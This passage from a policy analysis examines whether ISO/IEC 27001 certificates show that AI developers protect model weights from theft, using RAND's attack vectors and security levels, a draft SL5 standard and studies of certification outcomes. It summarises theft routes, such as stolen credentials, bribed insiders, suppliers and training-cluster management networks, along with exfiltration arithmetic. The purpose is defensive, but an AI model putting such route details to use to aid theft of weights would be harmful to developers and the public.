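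Birch then trains the model further to refuse dangerous requests. The earlier checkpoints lack this training, so a thief who wants a model without refusals might prefer one of them to the version Birch sells. Researchers also load copies onto shared research servers to run tests. Finally, Birch copies the finished weights to the machines that run its API and to a cloud company that sells access to the model.

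Now suppose that Birch's certificate covers "the ISMS supporting the Birch API".

| Where the weights are | What is there | Whether the scope covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving systems | Finished weights, usually in many copies | Probably, because the API cannot run without them |
| Training cluster | The model while it is in training | Not mentioned |
| Checkpoint storage | Saved versions, including some that do not refuse requests | Not mentioned, unless the API uses the same storage |
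| Research machines | Copies for tests and experiments | Not mentioned, although the scope may include researchers' accounts |
| Cloud partner | Copies for customers who buy through the partner | The partner's own certificate may cover the machines |

The scope probably includes the serving copy of the weights because the ISMS has to protect the information the service depends on. An API risk assessment that ignored the weights would be incomplete even if Birch cared only about its customers. But customers would notice an outage immediately and might never notice a theft of the weights, so they put less pressure on Birch to prevent theft.

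The API does not need the other copies for ordinary operation. Birch could turn off its training cluster for a month without customers noticing. It could therefore leave the cluster out of the scope of a certificate for its API without misleading customers, even though the cluster holds the weights of a newer and perhaps more dangerous model.

A thief needs only one complete copy of a model's weights, so strong controls on the serving systems would do little to stop someone who could read the checkpoints in a poorly protected research account. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping fewer copies or letting fewer people hold them. Anthropic writes that it runs internal evaluations within its own infrastructure and gives external evaluators access through the API, so outside testers can study a model without receiving its weights. This helps whether or not a certificate covers the machines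 Anthropic uses for its own tests.

### Why a place can be covered without being mentioned

If a scope statement omits training systems, auditors may still have examined some of the controls that protect them, because developers share much of their infrastructure between products and research. Birch might have a company-wide login system, one security team that investigates alerts and one process for removing the accounts of people who leave. If the API depends on that login system, an audit of the API could examine it. If Birch then required everyone to use hardware login keys, the training cluster would also be better protected, even though the cluster would not be listed on the certificate.

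Auditors of the API also have some reason to ask how finished weights arrive from the training cluster. They might examine the transfer, and perhaps who can start one, but they would have less reason to inspect every machine in that cluster.

EY CertifyPoint's certificates for AWS and Google each refer to an internal manual for restrictions on the ISMS. Such a manual could state clearly whether the ISMS covers research systems.

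The word "development" is also ambiguous. Schellman's certificate for Microsoft covers online services "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". Developing an ordinary web service means writing and testing software, but developing an AI service could also include training the model. If an AI developer's certificate used the same phrase, either reading would be reasonable, and the certificate alone would not show which one the auditors had used.

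Even with these possibilities, the training systems are more likely to be excluded than covered. A developer that had paid auditors to examine its training cluster would have good reason to say so, especially if governments and journalists were asking about theft. When a scope statement lists only products, it is sensible to assume that the auditors concentrated on those products and to treat the security of the training systems as unknown. Those systems are not necessarily insecure, because a developer can protect them well without having them certified.

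### Copies on a cloud company's machines

OpenAI writes that the infrastructure serving its products runs on "trusted cloud providers", and StackPosture lists Microsoft Azure as the host. Anthropic's website advertises access to Claude through AWS, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. A sales partner may store the weights on its own machines or pass customers' requests to machines that the developer controls, so a list of sales partners doesn't show where the weights are stored.

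When a developer uses a cloud company's machines, the cloud company decides who enters the data centre and who repairs the servers. The developer's auditors would not normally inspect the data centre themselves, and would accept the cloud company's certificate as part of the evidence that it is a suitable supplier. This saves work, and a large cloud company could hardly admit separate auditors for each customer.

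EY CertifyPoint's certificate for AWS covers AWS's headquarters, data centres, networks, server hardware and the resources that support the data centres. It lists 29 regions, such as Northern Virginia and Ireland, and many smaller sites. A region can contain several data centres, so a developer could not tell from the list whether the certificate covered the building that held its weights.

The certificate refers readers to a web page for the list of AWS services it covers. AWS can update that page without a new certificate, which is convenient because the company often introduces services. But someone who opens the page in 2026 may see a different list from the one the auditors considered in 2023. A careful customer would need a dated copy of the page as well as the certificate.

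Cloud companies and their customers divide responsibility for security. Suppose Birch rents storage from a certified cloud company, and one of Birch's engineers accidentally makes the folder of checkpoints public. A stranger could then download the weights even if the cloud company's buildings, hardware and staff all met the requirements. Birch is responsible for preventing this, so the cloud company's certificate is not evidence that Birch has done so.

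A risk can also go unexamined when both companies hold valid certificates. Suppose some of the cloud company's technicians can read the memory of the machines they repair. Birch's auditors might check only that Birch's contract forbids misuse and that the cloud company is certified. The cloud company's auditors might check a sample of technicians' access rights without knowing that one group of machines holds a frontier model. Both teams could do their work properly without either asking whether the protection was adequate for that model's weights.

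Microsoft and OpenAI supply each other. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's systems, and Microsoft's Copilot uses GPT-5 by default, with Anthropic's Claude models as an option. Help Net Security reports that outside model providers undergo security and privacy reviews before Microsoft integrates their models. Schellman explains that, under ISO/IEC 42001, a model's producer is part of the supply chain of a company that builds a service on the model, and that company is expected to ensure that the producer's practices are trustworthy.

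Microsoft's audited review of a supplier is thus some indirect evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. A review meant to protect Copilot's customers could concentrate on whether the model leaks their documents or gives harmful answers. Theft of the weights from the supplier's own training cluster would not necessarily affect those customers, so Microsoft would have less reason to examine that risk.

Microsoft's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is more directly relevant than OpenAI's to the copies of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines, because its scope listed the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's customers use those models. Microsoft's certificate may therefore have covered systems that run OpenAI's weights, while OpenAI's certificate covered different systems with copies of the same models. An outsider would need both companies' scope statements, and a list from OpenAI of where it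 keeps its weights, to find out which copies any auditor has examined.

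## How the audited controls compare with the ways weights can be stolen

Even if a certificate covered every machine that holds a copy of a model's weights, the controls on those machines might not stop the most capable attackers. RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, can serve as a benchmark for the controls because it lists ways to steal weights, groups attackers by their resources, and sets out the protection a developer needs against each group.

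### RAND's attack vectors and attackers

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring an attacker closer to copying the weights. It drew on the security literature and interviews with 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. For most vectors, it found evidence that someone had used the technique successfully against a real system. It also included some that experts considered new but likely to work, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

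| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A hidden weakness in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A second, less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
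| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | A break-in at a data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Equipment that arrives already compromised |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

A real theft would probably combine several of these categories of attack. But each can also give attackers a separate way in, and RAND warns that extra effort against one does not make up for a gap in another. For example, strong passwords do little to stop a bribed engineer who has a valid one.

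RAND also divides attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and matches a security level to each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in their 2026 study of research know-how:

| Class | Who it includes | People | Time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
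| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

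Insiders have much less money and skill than a crime syndicate, but they already have access. RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in the same category, OC3, because defending against either costs a similar amount. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a frontier developer could plausibly face one even if it isn't among any government's highest priorities.

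RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company. RAND then placed each measure against a vector in the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A developer that planned only for criminals and insiders could leave out the measures against all eight and still be certified, because ISO/IEC 27001 lets it set its own risk criteria.

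The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3. They apply to five environments: training, research, internal use, the public API, and copies that another organization runs on its own premises. This range is much wider than the product scopes most developers publish.

RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point, not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed estimates. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

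RAND set fixed security levels because organizations that define their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what they need to stop a given attacker. It considers letting a company define its own requirements reasonable only where the company mostly risks its own money.

The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends this framework to research know-how and leaves the levels for weights unchanged. It lists 44 vectors for know-how, six of them new, including former employees and people reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The new vectors matter less for weights, which are too large for a person to memorize.

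### Five routes and the controls that apply

The table below lists five ways to steal the weights and the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 most relevant to each. The standard does not prescribe what evidence an auditor must see, so the last column gives evidence an auditor could reasonably accept.

| Route | Relevant controls | Evidence an auditor could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Authentication information, access rights, privileged access rights, secure authentication | A login policy, settings that enforce it, a sample of accounts with signed approvals |
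| A bribed or planted insider | Screening, confidentiality agreements, segregation of duties, logging, monitoring | Completed background checks, signed agreements, logs that someone reviews |
| A supplier | Supplier relationships, supplier agreements, technology supply chain, cloud services | A supplier list, contracts with security clauses, the suppliers' own certificates |
| The management network of a training cluster | Segregation of networks, privileged access rights, configuration management, technical vulnerabilities | A network diagram, firewall rules, a list of administrators, update records |
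| Physical access | Physical security perimeters, physical entry, physical security monitoring, storage media | A site visit, visitor logs, camera coverage, or a data centre operator's certificate |

The standard has controls relevant to every route of theft, so a developer following it could not easily overlook one of these routes. The standard and RAND's levels differ in how strong the controls have to be.

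#### Stolen credentials

The Annex A controls on credentials mostly govern who can log in. From SL3 upwards, RAND tells developers to assume that an attacker has got in anyway, and to limit what the attacker could copy. It says nobody, including authorized engineers, should be able to read the weights directly. Engineers can instead use a narrow interface that the security team has reviewed, work on a machine that releases only a little data, or work on an isolated network in a room that storage devices cannot enter or leave.

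The machine that releases only a little data could delay a thief for decades or only months, depending on how many accounts the thief controls and how much of the file is useful. Suppose Birch's model takes up one terabyte and each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, which is RAND's example of a quota. A thief with one researcher's login would need about 83 years to copy the file, while a thief who controlled 50 such accounts would need 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, which reduces the 20 months to two.

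Birch could instead cap everyone's combined total. RAND mentions a cap of 1 per cent of the weights a year, but that would leave each of the 50 researchers about 17 megabytes a month. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were very useful and cost little, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

An auditor might examine Birch's limit under the control on data leakage prevention, and would check that Birch had set one and that it worked as planned. The control does not specify a rate, so a limit that would delay a thief by two months could pass as easily as one that would delay a thief by decades.

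#### Insiders

RAND excludes insiders from the threats SL2 addresses, even though it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 it calls for background checks on all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and training in reporting suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense report which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

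Screening is also an Annex A control, and an auditor can easily confirm that the checks took place. But the checks are a weak defence against a planted employee, because a capable state can prepare candidates long before they apply and make sure they have no suspicious history. RAND points out that a recruiter can also win over a loyal employee by pretending to represent somebody else and inventing a cause that fits the employee's beliefs.

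RAND therefore also recommends limiting what any one employee can do. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, no more than 20 people may copy the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. A hired team of attackers should also receive employee credentials to test what an insider could do. SL4 adds investor vetting and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

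A developer could adopt all of this under the control on segregation of duties. It could also satisfy that control with something much weaker, such as having one engineer write code and another approve it, while still letting hundreds of people read the weights. Some experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people who can read them falls to the low tens, while others said that such a reduction was unnecessary or impractical.

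#### Suppliers

Under ISO/IEC 27001, a developer can manage supplier security largely through contracts and reviews. RAND's stricter SL3 requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer itself. It also bars third-party services from accessing the weights and requires the weights to be stored on machines that no other organization uses, unlike many cloud machines.

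A supplier's certificate is poor evidence that it meets this test, because the supplier may have planned for weaker attackers than Birch has. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service would be enough for SL4. For SL5, it calls for hardware and software to come only from the developer or an extremely reliable source.

Few developers could meet that last requirement soon. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy research organization IAPS, notes that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, and argues that governments should map these dependencies and move production to more trusted places. A developer can record this risk in its risk assessment, but it cannot build a new supply chain alone.

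#### The management network

Administrators start, update and repair the machines in a training cluster through a management network. This network includes small controllers on each server and the software that assigns jobs and updates firmware, the low-level code built into hardware. An intrusion here can spread across the whole cluster, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The Foundation recommends that developers isolate the management network and treat it as one of their most sensitive systems.

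Several of RAND's measures would help protect the management network, although RAND does not list it as a separate vector. At SL3, production systems must install critical security updates, including firmware updates, within seven days. Staff must also compare the software that protects the weights with a trusted copy to detect changes. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points. Where available, it asks for confidential computing, which uses chip features to protect the weights while the model is running.

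A network diagram and a list of administrators would probably show if a developer had never thought about the subject. They would be less likely to reveal a forgotten connection between two networks, and they would not show how well the controllers would withstand a skilled attack.

#### Physical access

The audit and RAND's lower levels probably agree most closely on physical security. Auditors can see guards and try doors, and RAND accepts the data centres of standard cloud providers as sufficient for SL2. SL3 requires at least two locked or staffed checkpoints between any public area and the machines. Guards should search the premises frequently for intruders, for example every hour, and routinely for unauthorized devices, for example every month. The developer must also pay people to try to get in.

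SL4 bans devices near the weights and requires protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that use electromagnetic signals leaking from equipment. SL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters. Commercial data centres rarely need measures this strict.

### What common standards leave out of AI training

The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed widely used security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and several NIST frameworks, and looked for assumptions that fail in a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. Its main finding is that these standards were not designed for AI training.

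Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, are one example. The Foundation finds that existing standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoint systems or access to them. A developer that treats checkpoints as ordinary backups might make sure they can be restored without adequately restricting who can copy them. If an auditor asked Birch to restore a checkpoint and saw it succeed, the auditor would learn that Birch can recover from a crash, but not who else could have copied the file.

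Conventional defences watch the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre, and divide the inside into segments with inspection points between them. In a training cluster, most of the traffic passes between accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations, and its volume is enormous. The Foundation writes that these networks lack the usual inspection points, and that monitoring tools from office computing may not keep up. A developer could therefore apply the control on segregation of networks at the edge of the cluster and still see very little of the traffic inside it.

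The management network is another gap. The Foundation also identifies problems with suppliers and emergencies. Because only a few companies make the key hardware, buyers have little power to demand better security from them. If Birch suspects an intrusion halfway through a 90-day training run, it has to weigh the possible theft against the cost of leaving the whole cluster idle while it investigates. Developers also have no common vocabulary for such events, so two of them could record the same kind of theft under different names.

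The Foundation writes that the existing standards have worked in the environments they were designed for, and that many of their controls remain "foundational" to traditional data centres and office systems. It recommends starting with an established set of controls and adding to it for AI, instead of writing a new standard from scratch.

This analysis examines design assumptions and does not establish that any developer has lost weights through one of these gaps. A certified developer may also have closed them, since ISO/IEC 27001 allows organizations to add their own controls. But the Foundation notes that developers now have to improvise these controls without a consistent basis for assessing them. An auditor could check whether Birch followed its own rules for checkpoints, but would have no published benchmark for judging whether those rules were good.

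The US government has begun to work on one. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, analyses the threats and security gaps in AI data centres, building on earlier work on supercomputers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, links the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

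### Controls chosen for a named attacker

In their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) first define an attacker and then choose controls for it. The attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the support of a state. The writers belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being listed does not imply that they endorse the whole draft.

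The SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls. Many of the catalogue's entries contain blanks for the organization to fill in, which gives the organization some of the same freedom it has under ISO/IEC 27001. An overlay fills in some of those blanks. For example, the NIST control on visitors lets an organization decide what clearance people need to enter a facility without an escort. The draft requires the highest of five staff tiers, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

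If Birch adopted the draft, it would move the development of its most capable models to a network with no connection to the internet. Inside that network, it would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that Birch had tested and cryptographically signed could run there, and engineers could not write code interactively. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, so that copying the weights would take too long to be practical even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers would require encrypted physical media.

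The buildings would follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with shielding against electromagnetic leaks and a ban on wireless devices. Two people, at least one of them from the top staff tier, would have to approve operations on the weights. Where two sites exchanged data, Birch would install encryption devices from two different suppliers in series, in case one had a flaw or a hidden weakness.

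The authors acknowledge that the plan's limits on data transfer may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. They also ask developers to negotiate with chip makers years ahead, because current accelerators lack some of the necessary protections, which cannot be added after manufacture. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also favours protecting weights in hardware and calls defence against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

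The draft is unfinished, covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, and has no certificate or audit attached to it. The authors doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help, and they do not know whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against a state. They also differ from RAND on some details. For example, the draft calls for rescreening the top staff tier every 13 months, combined with intensive monitoring, while RAND calls for screening every six months even at SL3.

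Like ISO/IEC 27001, the draft leaves some decisions to the developer. The developer decides which models are capable enough to need SL5, sets the transfer limit based on its own threat assessment, and chooses how often to test whether data can escape. A developer that set a high capability threshold could follow the draft without applying it to any current model. Still, a reader who knew that a developer met the draft would know which attacker it had planned for, which an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not reveal.

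### Auditor days and attacker days

A certification audit also takes much less work than the operations RAND describes. Birch's first certification and the cycle that follows take about 49 auditor days over three years. RAND gives most attackers' time in phrases such as "several months", so the figures below assume a specific length for each class, with 20 working days in a month.

| Attacker class | Assumed effort | Person-days | Compared with Birch's 49 auditor days |
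|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 person for 5 days | 5 | 0.1 times |
| OC2 | 1 person for 4 weeks | 20 | 0.4 times |
| OC3 | 10 people for 4 months | 800 | 16 times |
| OC4 | 100 people for 1 year | 24,000 | about 490 times |
| OC5 | 1,000 people for 3 years | 720,000 | about 15,000 times |

The auditors cannot have looked for weaknesses as thoroughly as a crime syndicate might, let alone a state. They also divide their time between subjects as different as staff training and server rooms, whereas attackers can spend all their time on reaching the weights. A reader cannot reasonably infer from 49 days of sampling that nobody could find a way in with 24,000 days.

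However, the table does not show that Birch is insecure, because Birch's defence depends on its own security team, not its auditors. For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is larger. Birch has 2,000 staff, so its team would have 100 people, who would work 24,000 days a year, as many as the OC4 operation in the table. The audit samples this team's work. A company with a large, skilled security team would be much safer than one with two overworked security engineers, even if its audit were shorter.

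An auditor and an attacker also accomplish different things in a day. An auditor can ask for the network diagram and get it in minutes, while an outside attacker might need weeks to work it out. But a state can reuse tools and access from earlier operations.

### The case for certifying the basics

Supporters of certification can reply that most attackers do not need rare techniques because they can exploit ordinary mistakes. Certification targets these mistakes, such as accounts nobody closed, software nobody updated, and settings nobody checked. A developer that corrects them will keep out many attackers, even if states remain a risk.

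Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which techniques each class of attacker could use to steal research know-how. The experts rated exposed credentials, faulty configurations, social engineering and compromised software from suppliers as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because these techniques exploit the defender's human and process failures. Most of them are also on RAND's list of ways to steal weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-implemented security foundations are important, though they disagreed about much else.

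Basic security controls also matter against states. Using a secret software flaw risks revealing it and losing it for later operations, so a state has reason to try an exposed password first. Because RAND's levels are cumulative, a developer that spent heavily on shielded rooms but neglected its user accounts would not reach SL5, or even SL2.

Certification does address real causes of theft, but the reply also assumes that a certified developer meets a particular level of basic security. RAND defines such a level. To meet its SL2, for example, a developer must install security updates within seven days on employees' devices and within 21 days on production systems. The control on technical vulnerabilities in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 sets no deadline. If Alder's own policy allowed 90 days and Alder kept to it, an auditor could question whether the policy suited the risk but could not say that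 it broke a deadline in ISO/IEC 27001.

SL2 also requires an accredited outside firm to review the system and try to break into it before the developer considers it secure. A developer can be certified under ISO/IEC 27001 without commissioning such a test.

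## Whether certified organizations are harder to breach

Researchers have studied the profits and share prices of companies with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates much more closely than their breaches. One reason is that a certificate's benefit is hard to observe. Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues (2021) analyse certification as a "preventive innovation", an investment whose benefit is that something bad doesn't happen. Companies also keep some breaches secret and never notice others. *The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard* (2021), a review co-written by Podrecca, lists "possible outcomes" as only one of five themes in the academic literature.

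The best available evidence is therefore indirect and comes from the finances of certified companies, surveys of security measures, a simpler British certificate, and individual thefts.

### What happens to companies after certification

The largest financial study is *Information security and value creation* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2022), whose method Podrecca describes in his doctoral thesis. ISO does not collect company names from certification bodies, so the researchers searched press announcements and found 143 US-listed companies that had obtained ISO/IEC 27001 certificates between 2005 and 2018. They matched each with about seven uncertified companies, mostly in the same industry, with similar assets and similar performance two years before the certificate.

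The study then measured how much more each certified company improved than its matches. For example, if a company's return on assets (its profit as a share of what it owns) rises from 5 to 8 per cent while the median of its matches rises from 5 to 6 per cent, the study counts the extra 2 points as abnormal performance.

From two years before certification to two years after, the median abnormal gain was 1.55 points in return on assets and 4.89 points in annual sales growth. Both results were statistically significant, but almost all of the gain in sales growth appeared between the second and the first year before certification. Podrecca attributes this to companies benefiting while they prepare, which takes 6 to 18 months. Companies might also seek a certificate because they are already growing and their new customers demand one. The thesis found no abnormal gains in the year before that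 period, which makes a long-standing difference between the groups less likely but does not rule out a burst of growth that prompted the application.

These results are weak evidence of whether certification prevents theft. A certificate could raise profits by attracting customers or improving internal processes, even if it stopped no attacks. A developer could also lose its model weights to a foreign state and still report high profits for years.

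Other researchers have studied how share prices react when a company announces its certificate, and they disagree about the direction. Deane and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value of the firm*, found a positive reaction across 111 announcements. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security*, found, to their surprise, a negative reaction in an international sample. Podrecca reports that Hsu and colleagues found no relation in 2016, with a sample of fewer than 35 organizations.

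An earlier thesis from National Taiwan University, *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance*, also found no evidence of a benefit. It suggests that investors may see good security as an obligation rather than an advantage, and may regard a certificate that covers only part of a company as a half-hearted commitment. The second explanation would apply to many AI developers, whose published certificate scopes mostly name products. But investors usually know no more about a company's defences than other outsiders, so share prices mainly reflect investors' beliefs about certificates.

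### Studies that measure security more directly

Øyvind Toftegaard, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), studied how ISO/IEC 27001 certification affects the technical security of Norway's electricity grid operators. His analysis predicts a significant positive effect for small operators, is inconclusive for medium-sized ones, and indicates a negative effect for large ones, according to his NTNU page, *Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard*.

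One possible explanation is that small operators had little organized security before the standard gave them a reason to start, while large operators already had security teams, which then spent some of their time on paperwork instead. Another is that large operators with known problems may have been the most likely to seek a certificate. Frontier developers are closer to the large operators in size, but they run different systems. Toftegaard's later doctoral thesis concluded that regulators should set both managerial and technical requirements, which fits the view that a management standard alone is not enough.

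Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied security measures rather than certificates in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020 and 2021 that asked companies which of 20 measures they used and whether they had had to handle a cyber attack in the past year. Companies used 15 of the 20 measures on average, and 46 per cent had handled an attack.

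In the data, companies with more security measures reported more attacks, so the measures at first seemed harmful. This is probably because companies buy protection after an attack, and because attractive targets both buy more protection and suffer more attacks. Any comparison of certified and uncertified companies has the same problem. If developers seek certificates after a breach, or because states are interested in their models, certified developers could be breached more often than uncertified ones even if certification made them harder to breach.

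The researchers dealt with this by using a set of security instructions that the Israeli government had issued in 2017, well before the period the survey covered. They took the 993 companies that knew of the instructions and compared the 384 that had fully implemented them with the 609 that had not. The first group used 15.8 measures on average and the second 14.7. In the first group 42 per cent had handled an attack, against 49 per cent in the second. A rough estimate is therefore

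(49 − 42) ÷ (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ 6 percentage points fewer companies attacked per extra measure.

The full analysis also adjusts for company size, industry and use of cloud services. For large companies with high revenues, e-commerce and cloud services, the researchers estimate that adopting six basic measures, such as two-factor authentication and prompt updates, cuts the annual probability of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent.

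This is good evidence that ordinary security measures work, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The method assumes that following the instructions made a difference only through the measures the survey counted. If the companies that followed them were also more careful in ways the survey didn't count, the estimated effect of the 20 measures includes the effect of that extra care. "Handling" an attack also includes failed attempts, and a company cannot report a theft it never noticed. The study can support ISO/IEC 27001 certification only if certified companies use more of these measures.

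### Cyber Essentials as a comparison

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, specifies more of the protections an organization must have. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and prompt updates. The basic certificate requires a self-assessment that someone else verifies, and the "Plus" version adds independent testing of the organization's systems. Both certificates last a year.

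Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, tested the controls on paper. They drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from a public database, then examined the networks of four small British businesses and worked out which vulnerabilities applied to them. At least one business was exposed to 137 of the 200. Two researchers independently judged what would happen if the business used all five controls:

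| Result | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

Most of the partly mitigated cases depended on a software maker releasing an update. The British government's evaluation of the scheme cites a 99 per cent figure from this research, which seems to combine the first two rows.

The result assumes that businesses apply the controls almost perfectly, and it covers only remote attackers using widely available tools. Such and colleagues left out insiders, deception of staff, and advanced attackers who choose a specific target, all of which a frontier developer has to worry about when protecting its weights. Installing updates promptly contributed most to the result and access control least, but that order could easily be different for theft by an employee.

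The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a broader study by a consultancy for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, draws on surveys of 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never held a certificate. Among the certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the scheme's controls protected them against common threats. But the organizations without certificates were similarly confident in their own security, and the evaluators suspected that both groups were overconfident.

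DSIT's evaluation also includes harder evidence from insurance claims. In 2022, organizations with Cyber Essentials made 80 per cent fewer claims than organizations with the same insurance policy but without the certification. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK's cybersecurity minister put the figure at 92 per cent and said that the government could now "prove" that the scheme helps. In a later press release, the government again cited the figure as "proving it works".

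The claims data don't prove this, because careful organizations may be more likely to get a certificate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insurer covers 1,000 organizations. Of these, 200 are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of making a claim each year, while the other 800 have a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that 90 careful organizations and 10 others hold a certificate, and that the certificate has no effect.

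| | Careful | Others | Expected claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified (100) | 90 | 10 | 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 | 1.9% |
| Uncertified (900) | 110 | 790 | 1.1 + 79.0 = 80.1 | 8.9% |

Certified organizations could make 79 per cent fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect. Given what Such and colleagues found, the real effect is probably greater than zero, but the claims data are not enough to measure it.

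The British figures leave room for this kind of selection. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations, fewer than 1 per cent, held a certificate in early 2024. DSIT's evaluation acknowledges that certificate holders may be more inclined towards security, and most of them thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. But 35 per cent gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified. Those organizations had a reason to certify besides caution, so comparing their claims with those of similar firms that had no such contracts would be a fairer test.

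The evaluation also surveyed 53 organizations that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 per cent of them said that they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 55 per cent, and some of these organizations may have used other measures that worked just as well. Still, their answers are evidence that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not guarantee even basic technical protection.

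### Adverse selection and compliance on paper

If mostly careful organizations apply for a certificate, it will look more effective than it is. Adverse selection can have the opposite effect, because organizations with poor security have more to gain from a certificate that reassures customers and may be especially keen to apply if it is easy to get.

In the 2000s, some websites displayed "trust" seals from TRUSTe, a company that checked privacy policies. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* compared certified and uncertified sites using independent tests of whether they sent spam or distributed unwanted software. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman blamed lax verification, which let untrustworthy sites get the seal while many reputable ones did without it.

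An accredited ISO/IEC 27001 audit is much more demanding than those seals were, because it takes days of work and an accreditation body checks the certification body. This should discourage a company with almost no security. But a large developer with an adequate office network and a poorly protected training cluster can easily afford the audit and choose a scope that will pass. Adverse selection is therefore more likely in the choice of scope than in the decision to seek a certificate.

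Companies can also satisfy a standard on paper while changing little in practice. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann studied facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They found that facilities that implemented the standard more thoroughly had better environmental performance afterwards. Outsiders who saw only the certificates could not tell which facilities these were.

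ISO 14001 and ISO/IEC 27001 have similar structures and audits, so the same problem could well arise in information security. Podrecca's thesis notes an argument that certificates bring only a limited reputational advantage because customers know that some firms implement the requirements only formally. Regulators can measure pollution, but nobody outside an AI developer can measure how well it protects its model weights, so a developer that complied only on paper could escape notice for longer.

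### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

In 2023 Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group linked to the Chinese state, broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, published an unusually detailed account of how Microsoft, a certified company, lost one of its most valuable secrets.

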